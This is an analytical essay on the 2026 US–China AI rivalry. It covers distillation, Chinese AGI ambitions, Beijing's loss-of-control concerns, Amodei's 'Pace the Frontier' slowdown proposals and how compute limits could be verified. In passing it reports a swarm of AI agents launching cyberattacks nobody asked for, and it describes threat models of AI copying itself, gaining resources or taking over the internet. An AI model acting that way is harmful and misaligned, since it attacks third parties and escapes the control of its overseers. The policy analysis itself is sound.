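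The disagreement is mostly about how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chan also thinks it is only part of the explanation. He points out that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have published new techniques that American researchers recognise as real advances. DeepSeek, for example, designed a method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. He also lists smuggled chips and the use of data centres abroad as likely causes.

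Outsiders can check the published techniques, but no public figures support the official's ranking of causes, so Chan's view seems safer. If Chan is right, an American halt would slow the Chinese companies but probably not stop them.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies clearly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said so publicly, and in 2025 he said his laboratory was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and other media. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said the same year that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Jamestown uses Wu's remark to illustrate the Party-state's view, but Wu was speaking as the head of a company that sells computing power to AI developers.

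Liang and Wu, whom Brookings treated as exceptions, seem less exceptional now. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company also known as Z.ai, held a summit called AGI-Next, with speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

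Some of the work had started earlier, under other names. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own use of tools back into its training. It also found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian notes that neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI. Automating programming is useful whatever a company thinks about AGI, so an analyst who searches only for "AGI" will miss some of the most relevant work.

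This makes it fairly plausible that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped, which is the weaker version of claim 1. But those developers rely on a government that can tell them to stop, so whether they would go all the way to AGI depends partly on how much its leaders fear AGI.

### What Beijing is afraid of

Chinese regulators have taken loss of control seriously for at least two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this concern to a safety framework of September 2024, which included the possibility that future AI would copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. An update a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

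The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of more immediate dangers in an essay of September 2026. According to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, he listed six main risks, including one to the political regime. David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, highlighted the fear that cheap, convincing messages that seem to come from humans could undermine the Party's rule. Chen also warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. Sacha Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concluded that the Party worries most about its control of politics.

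VandeHei went further and wrote that China doesn't get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI". That was already hard to reconcile with the safety frameworks, and became harder in November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is slightly ambiguous, and some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

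*Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and the article may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy. In July a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had also called loss of control a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Zeng Yi, a brain scientist and AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came closer to supporting restraint. He said in 人民日报 (People's Daily, 2026) that it was better to slow down slightly than to lead humanity into disaster, but he does not set policy.

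If China's leaders fear an intelligence explosion, they have a reason to avoid building AGI, but also a much stronger reason to worry about America building it first. Leaders who thought AGI was decades away would feel neither pressure.

### Whether the 2025 reading still holds

The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account of the government better than it supports the common assumption that Chinese companies care only about practical uses. A national plan now includes exploring AGI, so it's no longer accurate to say Beijing ignores it. But the goal has no date, the numerical targets are for adoption, and there is still no public sign of a central crash programme. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything. That fits the evidence better than Jamestown's "top-priority project". The companies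 have changed more. After Moonshot and Zhipu released strong new models, a 2026 article in The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's economic priorities that China is not interested in the frontier.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. A very large one would need many advanced chips, which are scarce in China and which Chinese companies also want, so foreign governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. It would be much easier to hide a small research group or an order to a private laboratory to share its work with the army.

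Beijing's priorities could also change quickly. According to Chan, American restrictions in Trump's first term and again in 2022 and 2023 turned a decades-old chip policy into an urgent national effort. Clear evidence that an American company was close to AGI could make AGI similarly urgent for Beijing, though the shortage of chips would limit how fast China could respond.

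## What race talk does, and what happened when a slowdown was proposed

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, therefore considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The race narrative is the public claim that the United States and China are racing to AGI, which people use to argue for speed or against regulation. If a government believes the narrative, it may weaken its safety rules and distrust offers of cooperation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh saw some basis for the narrative, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

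Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and in his article with Loke for The Wire China, arguing that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. On this view, the companies tell politicians that any rule that slows them down could hand the world to an unsafe Chinese system. OpenAI came close to saying this in its letter to the White House. If politicians believe it, they regulate less, and the companies can race each other harder.

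### How talk could start a race

Suppose China's government has no plan to build AGI, but American officials say it does and that whoever builds AGI first will dominate. They speed up their own companies' work, cut off China's supply of chips and keep Chinese scientists out of joint work on safety. Chinese leaders can't be sure what the Americans believe, but they can see the chip controls, so they prepare for the contest the Americans describe. The Americans then point to those preparations as proof that they were right. In the 2013 model's terms, the talk has raised enmity on both sides.

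Some of these steps have happened. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the Biden administration reportedly imposed its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI. The United States also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to a trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. China responded to the chip controls with its crash programme for semiconductors, but it has no visible crash programme for AGI. The evidence for a self-fulfilling race is therefore fairly good for chips but still thin for AGI.

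A frightened rival might also do something more dangerous than join the race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

Race talk matters even if the US and China would be rivals without it. People usually reply that they would be, since the two countries disagree about Taiwan and trade, both want better drones and cyberweapons, and DeepSeek's founder wanted AGI without prompting from American speeches. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept much of this, and call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Ordinary rivals can still make deals about particular dangers, but a government that thinks the winner will take everything will see almost any concession as surrender.

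The Cold War offers an example for each side of this dispute. In the "missile gap" of about 1960, the Americans raced against a Soviet lead that didn't exist. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap, and the Americans kept building even after they learned in 1961 that the Soviets weren't ahead. They had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A race that began with a mistaken fear had become real, although the Cuban missile crisis also gave Moscow a reason to build.

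The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of trusting a rival's word. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The convention had no inspectors to check. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet cheating and removed one of the excuses for it.

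### A withdrawal in June and a proposal in September

Events in 2026 showed how the two governments responded when someone proposed holding AI back. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

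So the US government can take the country's best models off the market within days, without a new law, and competition with China didn't deter it from doing so. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that no government in a race would hold back its own side. But withdrawing a finished model for less than three weeks is a much smaller step than stopping work on the next one.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They agreed that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is close to claim 3 of the inevitability argument. But they drew a different conclusion, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

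Dario Amodei took up their phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

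The essay committed Anthropic only to giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

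Amodei didn't make Anthropic's own step conditional on China's actions. But according to Bauschard, he argued that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

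Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, he has also put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If both figures are right, the lead alone can't provide the time he wants. The United States would have to lengthen it by holding China back, or persuade China to slow down as well, and trying to hold China back makes it harder to persuade.

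Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei within hours, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown might reduce, did not agree. According to Parekh, Washington called the whole thing a hoax. The companies that agreed had committed to little, because nobody had yet defined what slowing down would mean.

### Beijing's reply

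Stan reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), the foreign ministry described the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", and Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down.

The Global Times, a Party newspaper, quoted three researchers criticising Amodei. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. That fairly describes the plan's main weakness, though the newspaper has an obvious motive to attack the plan. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people describe AI as the technology that will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Here a Chinese researcher has heard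 American claims about AI and concluded that the companies are part of the state's arsenal, which is how the self-fulfilling race is supposed to work.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Chip controls would therefore help its business as well as its safety plan. In July the company had urged tighter controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. None of this makes Amodei's warnings about AI false. But his advice on China deserves more suspicion than his advice on safety, because slowing down would require some sacrifice from Anthropic and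 chip controls would not.

Beijing has a stake in the dispute because it wants the chips. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects geopolitics more than a settled view of the risks, and could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. This at least gives China something to gain by agreeing. The controls would provide no leverage if they stayed in place whatever China did.

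### What the presidents agreed

Meanwhile, Trump hosted Xi on a state visit in September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

Two months later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The best chip China can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

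Three days after the new controls, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that AI's risks needed careful management, but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI development (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

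Bessent gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi urges both sides to "strengthen communication and coordination" so that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is an appeal about AI in general and doesn't commit either side to a rule about weapons.

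Bessent was describing one of the main achievements of his own administration's trip, so his account calls for some caution. It is plausible, though, because Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

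The two states can therefore agree on narrow limits while they compete, even in the week that one of them tightens its chip controls. Neither has agreed to slow development, and both have publicly resisted the idea. Their refusals are weaker evidence against a possible deal than they seem, because Beijing was responding to an American company's plan that included tighter controls on China, and Trump rejected a slowdown before anyone had negotiated one.

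### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law and announced what Anthropic would do without one. The company had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, listed the new steps:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest.
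- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.
- It is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The law he wants would go further by letting the government block the training or release of dangerous models and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

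None of the voluntary steps depends on China. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei still wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and he backs three bills on the subject. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", but within days he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

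The steps are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect with a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and even the 60-to-90-day wait in the proposed law would delay it by only about two months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but a company that delays one stage of its work can catch up in the others whether or not the model is right.

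Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, waiting 14 days before each one would delay it by 84 days.

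Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company had been facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, so it also had a reputation to repair. One day's share price is poor evidence of how much a longer slowdown would hurt the company, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would make it lose the race.

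The United States as a whole may have more room to slow down than a lead of a few months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many of them a country can put to work, so the United States could slow down and still be able to speed up again faster than China. He considers the objection that China might pool its computers while American companies keep theirs separate. This is a serious problem, because if four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only a little over twice as much computing power as a united China.

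### Checking that the other side has slowed down

A deal to slow AI would need verification, and the Soviet anthrax programme shows why. Negotiators would first have to decide what to measure. Leicht points out that even the American companies have not settled whether pacing means limits on what models can do, on computing power, or on how much of that computing power goes into developing new systems. Of these, computing power is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it depends on physical objects.

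Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so production records would give a rough total. Each new chip could also carry a traceable ID. The count would be less reliable for chips companies have already bought, for smuggled chips, and for China's growing domestic production, which Beijing would have to open to inspection.

Next they would have to find the data centres. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry standard in 2023, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to hide from satellites or anyone studying the power grid. A cluster of 5,000 would need 7 megawatts and could pass for a factory. Spying and satellites, which don't require the other side's permission, could probably find the large sites, but finding the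 small ones would take cooperation, informers or luck.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Inspectors could require data centres to keep records of their work, then rerun random samples to check that the records were accurate. But a model doing AI research can look much like a model serving customers, since in both cases the chips are running a finished system. Each government would also worry that the inspectors were stealing its secrets. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country can use alone and methods that need both. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

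A ban on very large new training runs therefore looks feasible to check, if both governments let inspectors in. A limit on the speed of research would be much harder to check, because a small team with modest computing power can develop better algorithms. The military understanding that Bessent described would be harder still, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a human approved a strike. The governments may have found that understanding easy to reach partly because neither expects to prove it is complying.

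Verification only has to catch serious violations, early enough for the other country to respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Yearly inspections might be enough if a secret project needed two years to gain that lead, but they would not be if self-improving AI could do it in three months.
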